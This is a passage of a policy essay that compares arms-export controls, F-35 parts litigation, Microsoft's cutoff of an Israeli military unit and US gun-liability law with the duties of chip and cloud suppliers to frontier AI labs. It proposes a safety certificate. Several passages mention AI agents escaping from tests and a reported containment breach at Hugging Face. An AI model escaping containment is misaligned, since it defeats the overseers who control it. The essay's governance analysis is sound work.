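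Nvidia's own conduct is also in question. Huang resigned on 12 November, around the time reports linked him to a former Megaspeed executive, and the board reinstated him on the day of the listing. In between, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked on CNBC, "Did Nvidia know their client?" He also asked whether it had made a robust effort to avoid selling to shell companies, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Nvidia has set up a board committee to oversee its compliance with export controls. Democratic lawmakers are examining whether the company influenced the Commerce Department's investigation.

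Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, doubts that listing Megaspeed will do much. The department left out a designation that extends the blacklist to foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. However, Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that another rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. If so, the omission matters mainly for less advanced chips.

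### Nvidia's own checks

*Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) relays a report that Nvidia drew up a list of approved buyers in Asia, sent inspectors into the field, and called customers to check that their businesses were genuine. Embassy staff do much the same for Blue Lantern.

On 3 November the Financial Times reported another measure. Five unnamed people said Nvidia had told cloud companies around the world that at least 51% of their business under new contracts must come from non-Chinese customers. Sales staff conveyed this orally, and no written version seems to exist. Nvidia would not confirm it, and said that American policy encourages cloud companies to take business from "everywhere they can".

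If the report is accurate, the limit is odd because it rises with a cloud company's new business. A company with $1 billion of new business could sell $490 million of it to Chinese customers, while one with $50 million could sell them only $24.5 million. A Chinese lab could still rent as much as it liked from a large enough provider. The limit may have been meant to help Nvidia's customers comply with an older rule, which Katten says applies when a restricted company is the main user of a data centre's capacity. An unwritten limit is also hard to enforce, because a customer that exceeds it can say that it misunderstood.

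Nvidia went much further after the November rules took effect. It told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a Financial Times story that CNA republished as *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. The newspaper's three sources didn't know whether the halt was temporary, and Nvidia declined to comment.

The halt was expensive. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, although that includes some sales to Taiwan and China. Some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that had planned to supply ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Customers with no Chinese business may also be waiting for servers. An executive at one cloud company complained that nobody knew how to apply for a licence, even though the 90 days had begun.

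Nvidia can evidently withhold chips from a whole region at short notice when it has a legal reason to. But a regional halt is crude and would be a poor model for dealing with a single careless lab.

### What these checks don't ask

Suppose a Chinese company that is careful about safety wants to rent 1,000 H100s from a data centre in Malaysia. The data centre needs a licence to serve the company. Suppose also that an American lab whose AI agents escaped from a test last month is installing 100,000 H100s in its own building next door. Under the new rule, the lab's supplier needs no licence and only has to report the shipment.

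The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to stop foreign rivals from training models that could help them develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, so it makes sense for its rule to cover who is using the chips and where. The rule puts the first of the two comparisons between chips and arms into law. It does almost nothing for people worried about the second, because an American lab passes every check however it runs its experiments.

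One exemption in the rule does depend on use. It covers computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, as long as they don't generate new content. To use the exemption, the supplier has to tell the bureau who the customer is, how much computing it gets and what checks the supplier made. (Katten warns that the exemption conflicts with the rule's introduction, under which such systems need a licence after 90 days.) Officials therefore seem to think that a supplier can find out, at least roughly, what a customer's chips are used for.

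The same rule abolished an earlier scheme that involved closer checks on data centres, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. Under the Data Center Validated End-User programme, officials reviewed matters such as an operator's security, and an approved operator could then import chips without a separate licence for each order. Even this scheme was meant to stop outsiders from stealing or misusing chips and models, and its reviews did not cover whether a lab could control what it built.

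### A certificate for a frontier lab

A supplier could ask a lab for a certificate that covers safety as well as identity. The person who signs it should have the authority to stop a training run, just as the official who signs for the rifles must be able to commit the ministry. The headings might be these:

| Heading | What the lab states | Can a chip seller verify it? | Can a cloud provider verify it? |
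|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Its legal name, owners and signatory | Yes | Yes |
| Equipment | How many accelerators it will use, and where | Yes, by visiting | Yes, from its own records |
| Other users | Who else may use the capacity | Partly | Partly |
| Purpose | Training, safety research or serving finished models | Hardly | Partly |
| Largest run | The most computing it will put into one model | No | Only its own share |
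| Testing | Which dangerous abilities it tests for, and the results | Through an outside evaluator | Through an outside evaluator |
| Containment | How it isolates agents during tests | Through an auditor | Partly, and through an auditor |
| Past incidents | Every containment failure in the last two years | Partly | Partly |
| New incidents | A promise to report failures within three days | Not in advance | Not in advance |
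| Stopping | The findings that would make it halt a run | Not in advance | Not in advance |
| Inspection | Consent to visits and to sharing an auditor's findings | Yes, by using it | Yes, by using it |

The first three headings come almost directly from an arms certificate, and the November rules already push suppliers to ask similar questions abroad. Equipment is clearly easier for a cloud provider to check, because it usually owns the machines. A chip seller would have to visit the building and check serial numbers.

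A cloud provider can also learn something about what a lab is using its chips for without reading the lab's data. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results constantly for weeks, whereas chips serving a finished model respond to requests that rise and fall during the day. The provider could probably tell the two apart from network traffic and power use. Distinguishing safety research from other research would be much harder, since both may involve training models and running agents.

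If a lab buys computing from several suppliers, none of them can verify the size of its largest training run alone. The American rule deals with a similar problem by counting linked data centres together. A lab could give all its suppliers the same certificate and let an auditor add up the computing. Suppliers such as Google and Amazon also compete with Anthropic, so they shouldn't be able to read its training plans. They need to know only whether the auditor found the certificate's statements true.

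The customer's statement about containment matters most, but a supplier can verify only part of it. A cloud provider can see whether the machines used for a test are connected to the internet. It can't easily judge whether an agent could find another way out, such as through trusted software that does have a connection. An auditor could try to break out and report what happened, but a failed attempt wouldn't prove that a more capable model would also fail.

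A lab might leave embarrassing incidents off the list, but the supplier can compare the list with what victims, journalists and outside evaluators have reported. If OpenAI signed such a certificate without mentioning the break-in at Hugging Face, any supplier would notice. The certificate is useful even if the supplier can't investigate everything, because a lab that hid an incident would have signed a false statement rather than merely kept quiet, and the supplier can specify the consequences in the contract.

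A lab's promise to stop a run resembles a buyer's promise not to re-export. Nobody can verify it when the lab signs, and the temptation to break it comes later, when the run has cost a lot of money and a rival is close behind. Exact wording would help. A lab that promises to stop "if serious concerns arise" can always say that the concerns weren't serious, but if it promises to stop whenever an agent reaches an outside network without permission, an auditor can check the logs to see whether it did.

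## Spare parts, maintenance and cloud service as continuing supply

If the logs show that a lab has broken its promise, the supplier has to decide whether to go on serving it. A company that repairs jets or rents out computers faces this decision with every repair or hour of use, while a company that sold rifles outright does not, because it has already handed them over.

Suppose a dealer sells a van to a militia in January and has no reason to be suspicious. In March, newspapers report that the militia uses its vans to drive prisoners to their execution. A mechanic who has read the reports replaces the van's brakes in April. Replacing the brakes contributes less than selling the van, but the mechanic does it knowingly, so in Lepora and Goodin's terms he has a case to answer and the dealer doesn't. If he services the van again in May, he has a second case to answer.

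A mechanic who services a van is better placed than the dealer who sold it to find out how it is being used, because he sees the mileage and the bullet holes. If the mechanic refuses to work on the van, it will sooner or later break down, whereas the dealer would have to get it back to stop its use.

A year's service contract that the mechanic signed innocently in January doesn't excuse the repair he makes in April. The prisoners never agreed to the contract, and a promise to the militia can't cancel what he owes the prisoners. He may have to pay for breaking the contract.

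A seller who can't stop supplying later has to be more careful at the start. The mechanic can reasonably accept a customer he has some doubts about, as long as he would really turn the van away if the doubts proved right.

### BAE Systems and the Saudi air force

When the Saudi-led coalition began bombing Yemen in March 2015, the Saudi air force was flying Tornado and Typhoon jets from BAE Systems alongside American F-15s. BAE was still delivering the last of 72 Typhoons Saudi Arabia had ordered in 2007. It also supplied spare parts, repairs, upgrades and training, and employed several thousand people in the country. The Campaign Against Arms Trade calculated from the company's accounts that BAE earned about £15 billion from sales and services to the Saudi military between 2015 and 2019.

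A former BAE employee told the Channel 4 programme *Dispatches* in 2019 that without the company's staff, no Saudi jet would be flying within seven to fourteen days. His estimate, which presumably covered only the British-made jets, was never tested because BAE kept working. The supply of parts also mattered. Germany stopped arms exports to Saudi Arabia after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018. A few months later Jeremy Hunt, the British foreign secretary, complained to his German counterpart that the halt would leave British firms unable to fulfil their Typhoon and Tornado contracts.

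BAE's staff could see how often the jets flew and which parts wore out, though not necessarily where the bombs fell. Others were reporting that, and in January 2016 the press revealed that a UN panel of experts had documented 119 coalition sorties linked to violations of the laws of war. From then on, BAE had good reason to ask the Saudis what its maintenance was helping them do.

BAE said publicly that the decision belonged to the government. Its chairman, Roger Carr, told shareholders in 2016 that BAE would stop when the government told it to. BAE later said that it provided equipment, training and support under agreements between the British and Saudi governments, complied with export law and worked under British government oversight.

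These agreements did limit BAE's freedom, because walking away would have meant breaking commitments to its own government as well as to the Saudis. The jets also helped to defend Saudi Arabia against missile and drone attacks by Yemen's Houthi rebels. But that was a better reason to keep maintaining the Typhoons, which can intercept other aircraft, than the Tornados, which were built to strike targets on the ground. BAE could at least have asked both governments to treat the two aircraft differently. Its public statements gave little if any sign that the news from Yemen might change its own view of the work.

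A company that stops supplying only when the government tells it to depends on officials to reconsider permissions they have already given. After the appeal judges faulted the government's decisions in June 2019, Britain stopped granting new licences for arms that the coalition might use in Yemen, but exporters could keep shipping under the licences they held. Courts in two countries have since heard cases about existing permissions to export parts for the F-35, which Israel has used in Gaza.

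### The Dutch warehouse

The Netherlands has one of three regional warehouses for American-owned F-35 parts, according to Castanet's *Dutch high court orders government to reevaluate license*. Deliveries to Israel went out under a general licence that a minister had issued in 2016. The licence had no end date and no delivery needed separate approval, according to Pijnenburg, Tjepkema and Smeulders in *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts*.

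After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and Israel responded in Gaza, the minister reconsidered the licence and left it in force. Ministers said they couldn't establish that Israel's F-35s were involved in serious violations, and they warned that stopping deliveries might put the warehouse's position in doubt, as NL Times reported. Three Dutch groups, Oxfam Novib, Pax and The Rights Forum, went to court. They lost in December 2023 but won on appeal on 12 February 2024.

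Dutch appeal judges found a clear risk that Israel would use its F-35 jets in serious violations of humanitarian law. According to JURIST's *Netherlands appeals court orders stop to the export of fighter jet parts* (2024), they thought Israel was paying too little attention to what its attacks did to civilians. They gave the Dutch government seven days to stop delivering parts. The government complied but appealed the same day. Its *State lodges appeal in cassation against judgment on distribution of F-35 parts* (2024) argues that the judges had not sufficiently respected the State's right to determine foreign policy.

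Government lawyers also used the replaceability argument, saying that the United States would deliver the parts anyway. The argument is more plausible here than in most arms sales, because the Americans already owned the parts and had two other regional warehouses.

On 3 October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court (2025) overturned the appeal ruling. It held that a minister may reassess a licence when circumstances change but has no duty to do so. The Arms Trade Treaty and the EU's rules only "encourage" reassessment. However, a minister who does reassess must apply the clear-risk test and stop the exports if they fail it. In 2023 the minister had instead asked whether foreign policy and security considerations stood in the way of deliveries.

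The court also ruled that the three groups could rely on the export rules, because the rules exist partly to protect civilians such as those in Gaza. But it said the appeal judges should have sent the decision back to the minister instead of applying the test themselves. It gave him six weeks to decide again, and his new decision could be challenged in court. Deliveries to Israel remained banned in the meantime.

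The court's legal adviser, the Procurator General, had concluded that ministers must reassess a licence when new information points to a clear risk. The court's reading of the treaty is more convincing, since "encouraged" is an odd way to express an obligation. But under its ruling, a minister can avoid having to suspend an old licence by never reviewing it. If the licence never expires, an assessment from 2016 could still be the basis for deliveries to a war that began seven years later. A company setting its own rules would do better to follow the Procurator General's view.

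The Dutch government kept its ban on exporting F-35 parts to Israel, saying within hours of the ruling that resuming exports would be unreasonable in the circumstances, according to TRT World's *Netherlands keeps F-35 parts ban on Israel despite court ruling* (2025). Three days later, ministers accepted in a letter to parliament that they could not consider wider foreign-policy interests in the new assessment (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2025). They also worried that the case might make the Netherlands look like a less reliable partner.

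Israel and Hamas agreed to a ceasefire on 10 October. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported on 14 November that a month was too short to judge whether it would last, so Israel would remain excluded and ministers would review the exclusion within six months. The Dutch government's *Verslag Raad Buitenlandse Zaken Handel van 22 mei 2026* (2026) reports that they did so in mid-May 2026, kept Israel excluded and promised another review within six months. The Netherlands has been reassessing the licence regularly, although its highest court says it doesn't have to.

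The ban covers parts whose final destination is Israel, but the Dutch government pointed out to parliament that the appeal ruling did not deal with parts that Dutch companies make or maintain for other F-35 countries. This leaves a large gap, because some of these parts could end up in Israeli jets. *Motie van het lid Dobbe c.s* (Dobbe, 2024) cites a minister's admission that it was "not clear" who the end user would be. The motion asked the government not to export any F-35 parts unless it could rule out their reaching Israel and contributing to human rights violations there.

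### Britain's exemption for the spares pool

Britain makes more F-35 parts than any country except the United States, and it is the only source of many of them, including the ejection seats. British parts go to assembly lines in the United States, Italy and Japan, and into a Global Spares Pool that Israel can draw on. Officials generally cannot tell who will receive a part from the pool.

The High Court's *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2025) records that officials began reviewing export licences for Israel on 9 October 2023, two days after the Hamas attack. In July 2024 they concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with humanitarian law, mainly because of its treatment of detainees and the effects of the war on civilians. The foreign secretary advised that he could only conclude that there was a clear risk.

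On 2 September 2024 Britain's business secretary suspended licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza. He exempted F-35 parts unless exporters could identify them as going to Israel. The defence secretary had warned that Britain couldn't cut off Israel alone without affecting the whole programme, and that even a brief disruption would damage international security and American confidence in Britain and NATO. The government's criteria require it to refuse licences when the risk is clear. But the statement that introduced the criteria allowed ministers to make exceptions by announcing them to Parliament, and the business secretary used that power.

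Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exemption. On 30 June 2025 the High Court refused permission for the claim on every ground. The judges held that a British court could not decide whether the exemption broke treaties that Parliament had not made part of domestic law, and that defence and foreign relations were matters for ministers, who answer to Parliament. They accepted that Britain had no realistic prospect of persuading its partners to stop supplying Israel.

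In rejecting one of Al-Haq's arguments, they also said that the exemption did not create the grave risk to life in Gaza and that suspending exports would not remove it. That is probably true, since Israel has other aircraft, but it doesn't show that British parts made no difference. The government's whole case was that the parts were too hard to replace for the programme to do without them. If losing them would have grounded allied jets, it would presumably have grounded some Israeli ones too.

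On 12 November 2025 the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2025). The business secretary had deliberately departed from his criteria, so a claim that he had misapplied them could not succeed. It was for ministers to decide whether national security outweighed their own finding about Israel. The judges also accepted that ministers could rationally decide this without assessing how serious the violations might be, because ministers could conclude that the need to supply the pool would outweigh any such risk.

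That is a poor way to weigh a risk, even if it is lawful. If no amount of harm in Gaza could have changed the decision, the careful finding of clear risk was irrelevant to these parts. Ministers could at least have treated the exemption as temporary and asked their partners to start tracking where spares went.

The British judges did not have to decide whether ministers must reassess old licences, because ministers had already reassessed them. Judges in both countries left the final decision to the government, but a Dutch minister who finds a clear risk must stop the exports, while a British minister can make an exception. This difference matters less in practice, because both governments stop parts they know are going to Israel and neither has stopped supplying its other partners.

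### From chips to rented hours

A cloud company usually knows which customer is using which machine, so it has less excuse than a contributor to a shared pool. For other compute suppliers, much depends on what they still do after delivery:

| How the lab gets its computing | What the supplier keeps providing | What the supplier can see | What happens if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips bought outright | Nothing | Very little | The lab keeps its chips |
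| Chips that need drivers and repairs | Software updates and spare parts | Faults and requests for help | The lab slowly loses capacity |
| Capacity rented by the hour | Machines, power, network and staff | The account, the amount of use and the pattern of traffic | The work stops almost at once |

The middle row looks like BAE's position, because large clusters of chips need constant attention. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia accelerators. Unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times, nearly eight times a day, and more than half of these faults were in the accelerators or their memory.

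But many of these faults need only a restart, and a lab can do much of the work itself. Suppose 5% of a lab's chips fail for good each year and the maker refuses to replace them. A lab with 100,000 chips would still have about 86,000 after three years, when it would probably want newer ones anyway. It could also keep running the last version of the driver, the software that lets a computer use the chip, though it would miss later improvements and security fixes. If the former BAE employee was right, the Saudi jets would have stopped flying within two weeks. A chip maker would have far less power over a lab by withholding repairs than by withholding its next delivery.

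Renting out computing capacity is the clearest case of continuing contribution. If a lab's agents escape from a test on Monday and its cloud provider learns of this on Tuesday, the computing the provider supplies on Wednesday is a new contribution, made with that knowledge. The provider can't excuse it by saying that the lab looked careful when they signed the contract.

### What Microsoft learned about Unit 8200

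On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published a joint investigation into Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency. They reported that since 2022 the unit had been storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud, mostly on servers in the Netherlands. Intelligence sources told them that officers had used the recordings to help prepare air strikes in Gaza.

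Microsoft had investigated its work for the Israeli military before. In May 2025, after press reports and employee protests, it said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It added that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

After the August press report, Microsoft hired an outside law firm for a second review. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled" some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Smith said the reviewers had used the company's own financial records, internal documents and messages, and had not looked at the customer's data. This material supported parts of the report, including details about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands.

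Microsoft therefore held some of the evidence itself. It could see how much storage the ministry was using and where, but it seems to have needed journalists to explain what that might mean. A provider that promises not to read its customers' data will often be in this position. The promise is valuable, for example to people who keep medical records in a cloud, so the provider needs other ways to learn of misuse. It could give employees and outsiders a safe way to report misuse, and check their reports against its own records without waiting for a newspaper to investigate.

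Microsoft acted 50 days after the investigation appeared. That was quick compared with the Dutch litigation, but the recordings had begun to arrive about three years earlier, and it was too late to keep the unit from using them. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August report and, according to the paper's sources, planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

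A frontier lab would find it harder to leave its provider at short notice. It could copy a half-trained model to another provider fairly quickly, but would struggle to find another 100,000 accelerators to continue training, particularly in a shortage. Cutting off a training run can therefore achieve more than cutting off storage, if the provider acts before the run is finished.

Microsoft was also able to withdraw particular services from one unit while continuing other work for Israel, including cybersecurity. Britain said it couldn't do the same with F-35 spares because the rules of the programme it had joined did not let one partner exclude a customer. A cloud company that rents machines through resellers could end up in a similar position if it doesn't insist on knowing who is using them.

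### The costs of stopping

Stopping supply can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. British ministers feared for the defence of NATO countries, and a lab's customers may include hospitals and companies that rely on its models every day. But these customers need only the finished models, so a provider could stop a dangerous training run and leave the computers that serve them running. Serving customers took only about a quarter of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. The provider should also be careful not to switch off the machines that a lab uses to monitor its agents, since that could make an accident more likely.

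Breaking a contract is expensive, but it often costs less than the size of the contract suggests. Suppose a cloud company has agreed to supply $10 billion of computing over five years and stops after two, with $6 billion left. In a shortage, it can rent most of the machines to somebody else. If the lab has to pay 20% more elsewhere, it could claim the extra $1.2 billion, along with its losses from the delay. A court might award more or less, depending on the contract. Avoiding that expense would be a weak excuse for helping with a run that the provider believed might kill thousands of people. If the danger is slight or the evidence poor, the provider should usually keep its word. The choice would be easier if it had agreed on conditions with the lab in advance.

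A supplier that leaves also loses whatever influence it had over the customer. British ministers similarly said that close ties with Saudi Arabia allowed Britain to train the Saudi air force in the laws of war. Influence is a good reason to stay if the supplier can point to something the customer changed because of it, but a poor one if the supplier has raised concerns for years without result. A customer also has little reason to listen if it knows its supplier will never leave.

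A short suspension may preserve more influence than a complete break, because the lab has something to gain by fixing the problem. It is also easier to undo if the supplier was wrong. A cloud provider can restore access in a day. BAE would have found it much harder to bring thousands of staff home and then send them back, which may be one reason companies in its position wait for a government to decide.

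## Gun makers' liability for how they distribute

In the United States, a gun shop needs a federal licence, but gun makers and their distributors choose which licensed shops to supply and on what terms. Cities and victims of shootings have sued over those choices. New York City accused makers, distributors and shops of knowing that their guns were reaching criminals and choosing not to put safeguards in place. Such suits are the domestic counterpart to export control, because they concern whether a company should be held responsible for strangers' crimes when it could have sold more carefully.

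### The shield law of 2005

Congress stopped most of these suits on 26 October 2005. Under the United States Code's *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms* (2022), nobody may sue a maker or seller of guns or ammunition over someone else's criminal misuse of them unless the suit fits one of six exceptions. Courts also had to dismiss pending suits. Congress reasoned that the industry was already heavily regulated, that it should not pay for harm "solely caused by others", and that plaintiffs were using judges to bypass legislatures. By writing "solely", Congress assumed part of the answer, since the plaintiffs claimed that the companies had contributed to the harm.

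Three of the exceptions have little to do with distribution. They cover defective guns, broken contracts and enforcement by the attorney general. A fourth allows victims to sue a person convicted of supplying a gun for a crime.

The fifth covers *negligent entrustment* and sellers who break certain safety laws. Negligent entrustment means supplying a gun to someone the seller knows, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously. For example, a shop could be liable for selling a pistol to a man who is threatening to kill his neighbour. Victims can't use negligent entrustment against a maker unless the maker also counts as a seller under the statute, according to Everytown Law's *Negligent Entrustment Exception*, part of a manual that a gun-control group's lawyers wrote for people suing the industry.

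A suit over a maker's distribution therefore usually depends on the sixth exception. It applies if the company knowingly violated a state or federal statute on selling or marketing guns, and the violation was a close enough cause of the harm. One example it lists is helping someone sell a gun to a buyer who cannot legally have one. New York City's suit failed this test in 2008 because an appeals court held that the general nuisance law the city relied on was not a statute about gun sales.

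### What Mexico alleged

Mexico has one gun shop and issues fewer than 50 gun permits a year. Its government says that as many as 90% of the guns recovered at its crime scenes came from the United States. In 2021 it sued seven American makers, including Smith & Wesson, Colt and Glock. To get past the shield law, it argued that they had aided and abetted illegal sales by gun shops. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) sorts the allegations into three groups:

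- **Dealers.** A small minority of shops made most of the sales to traffickers. The makers knew which shops these were and kept supplying them.
- **Distribution.** The makers could have forbidden shops to sell guns in bulk to one customer or to sell from home, and could have monitored their sales. They did none of this.
- **Design and marketing.** The makers produced military-style rifles that cartels wanted, pistols with names such as "El Jefe", and guns whose serial numbers criminals could remove.

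A trial judge dismissed Mexico's suit in 2022, and appeal judges revived it in January 2024. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity*, by a scholar who had signed a brief supporting Mexico, quotes a scenario the appeal judges used. A maker, a distributor and a dealer stand side by side at the border. The maker passes ten guns along the line, and the dealer hands them to ten customers, eight of them well-known buyers for a cartel. The maker then adjusts its advertising to please the cartel and repeatedly supplies more guns. The judges thought Mexico's allegations were fairly similar.

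### Sugar, morphine and social media

To decide when a seller becomes an accomplice, the Supreme Court could draw on older cases such as *United States v. Falcone* (1940). The defendants in that case had sold sugar, cans and similar goods that ended up with illegal distillers. Learned Hand, the appeal judge, held that a seller is an accomplice only if, beyond supplying goods on the open market, he takes steps to "promote" the crime and "make it his own". The Supreme Court upheld Hand's decision on the narrower ground that the evidence didn't show the sellers knew about the distillers' conspiracy.

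Three years later the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Direct Sales, a mail-order drug wholesaler in Buffalo, for conspiring with a country doctor named John Tate. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. By late 1939 Direct Sales was sending Tate 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times the average doctor's rate by weight.

The Bureau of Narcotics had warned the company in 1936 that its drugs were reaching illegal channels. The company's officers replied that they sold only to registered buyers who used the official order form, according to the trial court's opinion on vLex. The company stopped listing lots of 5,000 tablets but kept offering discounts on smaller lots. When Tate ordered 1,100 tablets on one form, it sent him 1,000, told him to order the rest on a separate form, and attached a red sticker suggesting that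 he plan ahead and use the discounts.

The justices held that Direct Sales had gone beyond knowledge and indifference to "stimulation" and "instigation". They rejected its claim that a signed form ended its responsibility, which is a useful precedent against relying too heavily on end-use certificates. They also distinguished morphine and machine guns from sugar, because a large order for a restricted drug can prove that the seller knows what the buyer is doing, while a large order for sugar may prove nothing. Even so, they thought a seller might escape a conspiracy charge if it knowingly supplied a lawbreaker for some time without encouraging him to buy.

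*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) applied similar reasoning to services. Victims of an ISIS attack sued Twitter and other social media companies, alleging that the companies knew ISIS supporters used their platforms to recruit and raise money but failed to remove them. The Supreme Court ordered the suit dismissed because the companies had treated these users like any others and had, at most, "stood back and watched".

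### Why Mexico lost

On 5 June 2025 all nine justices ruled against Mexico. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion follows Hand in requiring that an accomplice take part in a crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". Three further principles make this hard to prove against a supplier. A plaintiff should normally identify specific crimes, and must show that the help was pervasive if the claim covers a whole category of crime. Failing to act rarely counts as aiding a crime unless another law requires action. Ordinary business that occasionally helps a criminal is also unlikely to count.

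Mexico's allegations about dealers came closest to meeting this standard. Kagan had little doubt that some shops sold to traffickers and that the makers knew it. But the makers sold to distributors, who sold to the shops. Mexico had not identified the guilty shops or given good reason to think the makers could identify them. It had cited a 2010 newspaper list of 12 shops whose guns often turned up at Mexican crime scenes, but the article said the shops' size or location might explain this. Mexico also said the makers supplied every shop on the same terms, whereas Direct Sales had given Tate special encouragement.

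The other allegations were weaker. One was that the gun makers did not impose controls on shops, which was only a failure to act. Another concerned the guns' design, but many law-abiding Americans buy military-style rifles, and a pistol with a Spanish name may appeal to them as well as to a cartel.

Under the resulting rule, a company aids and abets a crime only if it actively helps and wants the crime to succeed. Selling generally available goods while knowing that some customers will misuse them isn't enough, even if the company could do more to stop them.

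The ruling is convincing on design, but it requires a lot from a plaintiff who hasn't yet seen the makers' records. The *Just Security* scholar makes a similar complaint. In the appeal judges' scenario, everyone at the border can see who is buying, but Mexico could hardly show how much the makers saw without internal documents, which plaintiffs usually get only if their suit survives this stage. Mexico avoided part of this problem in a separate 2022 suit against five named dealers in Arizona.

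Justices Clarence Thomas and Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separate opinions. Thomas suggested that a plaintiff might need an earlier court finding that the company had broken the law. Jackson stressed that Mexico hadn't tied its claims to particular breaches of a statute, and that legislatures, not courts, should decide what the industry must do. In *US Supreme Court*, Celis (2025) welcomes the judgment but considers both opinions more restrictive than Kagan's.

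### State laws on reasonable controls

Ten state legislatures have taken up the task that Jackson described by passing laws that set standards for the gun industry, according to Everytown Law's *Predicate Exception*, another chapter of the manual. New York passed the first in 2021. It requires companies to use "reasonable controls and procedures", such as screening buyers and securing stock, to keep guns from thieves, traffickers and *straw purchasers*, who buy a gun for someone else while claiming it is for themselves. People harmed by a breach can sue. These laws deal with gun sales specifically, so a company that knowingly breaks one can lose its federal protection.

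The industry's trade association challenged New York's law, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 2025, reasoning that Congress had not meant to protect companies that violate state law. One judge, Dennis Jacobs, agreed only because an earlier decision bound him, and called the law "nothing short of an attempt to end-run" the shield. He has a point, because a duty to use reasonable controls restores much of the liability for carelessness that Congress had removed. But Congress wrote the exception for violations of state statutes, and it can narrow that exception if it dislikes the result.

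Other courts applied the Mexico ruling or the state laws later in 2025, with different results:

- A federal judge in Minnesota let a suit against the retailer Fleet Farm continue, because it alleged that the shop knew a particular customer was a straw purchaser.
- New York appeal judges allowed victims of a mass shooting to sue the maker of a magazine lock. The lock was supposed to keep a rifle legal, but the maker had allegedly shown customers how to remove it.
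- An Illinois judge let Chicago sue Glock under that state's law over pistols that buyers can easily turn into machine guns.
- A federal judge in Vermont dismissed claims against a maker and a distributor over a shooting in California. Their alleged help consisted of selling and marketing the rifle in Nevada, where it was legal.

The first two suits described help to a particular customer or with a particular violation, which is what Mexico's lacked.

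The law was still unsettled in 2026. Some challenges to the state laws were continuing that April, when the manual appeared in print as Everytown Law's *Firearms Litigation* (2026). No challenge had overturned a whole law, although a federal judge in California had blocked a ban on "abnormally dangerous" products in 2024. A Senate discussion draft from June, the Office of Senator Curtis' *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), would revise the shield's definitions and require courts to dismiss pending suits that the shield covers.

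### Resellers, small cloud firms and frontier labs

Many chips, like guns, reach their users through a chain of intermediaries. A chip maker sells to a server manufacturer, which sells to a reseller or small cloud firm, which rents the machines to customers the chip maker never deals with.

The small cloud firm is in the position of the gun shop. It deals with the customer directly and may notice that a new company with no staff wants 1,000 accelerators and is paying through a stranger's account. If the firm learns that this company is a front for a blacklisted one, it knows about a specific violation, as Fleet Farm allegedly did. The firm can't protect itself by arranging not to find out, because American courts treat *wilful blindness* as knowledge when someone believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. Survivors of a 2018 school shooting in Texas used this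 doctrine against an online ammunition seller, arguing that it had designed its website to avoid learning customers' ages. The Texas courts let the suit go ahead.

The chip maker is more like Smith & Wesson as long as it knows only that some resellers break the rules. That changed for Nvidia in May 2025, when investigators asked about its sales to Megaspeed and Nvidia learned the name of a suspect. Under the Mexico ruling, it is unclear whether Nvidia could have been aiding and abetting if it had kept supplying Megaspeed on ordinary terms. Export law is stricter, because an exporter can violate it without wanting the buyer to break the law.

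A supplier that sells directly to a frontier lab can't say that its customer is two levels down the supply chain or impossible to identify. It negotiates with the lab, knows how much the lab is buying and may install the machines itself.

The supplier can instead argue that there may be no crime to assist, because a lab that trains a model carelessly in Texas may be breaking no criminal law. Accelerators sold inside the United States are also more like sugar than morphine, because almost anyone may buy them, so the supplier can infer little about a buyer's intentions from a huge order. It could infer more from the same order if it came from a data centre in Malaysia, where a licence may be necessary.

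However, the Mexico ruling protects compute suppliers less than it might seem to, because the shield law covers only guns, ammunition and their parts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, a law professor's comment that approves of the ruling, points out that Mexico had to allege aiding and abetting because proof of carelessness would not have been enough under that law. People injured by a lab's model could sue the lab's chip supplier for ordinary negligence. They would have to persuade a court that the supplier owed them a duty of care and that its carelessness caused their injuries, which might be difficult, but they wouldn't have to show that the supplier wanted anyone to commit a crime.

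### Active help with a training run

Suppose a future statute makes it a crime to start a large training run without first testing the lab's containment. A lab decides to skip the test, and its cloud provider knows. The cases suggest roughly these answers:

| What the provider does | Is it aiding and abetting? | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|
| Rents the lab standard capacity on its usual terms | Uncertain, but probably not | *Taamneh* |
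| Doesn't monitor the run | No, unless a law requires monitoring | *Smith & Wesson* |
| Offers a special discount if the lab makes the run bigger | Probably | *Direct Sales* |
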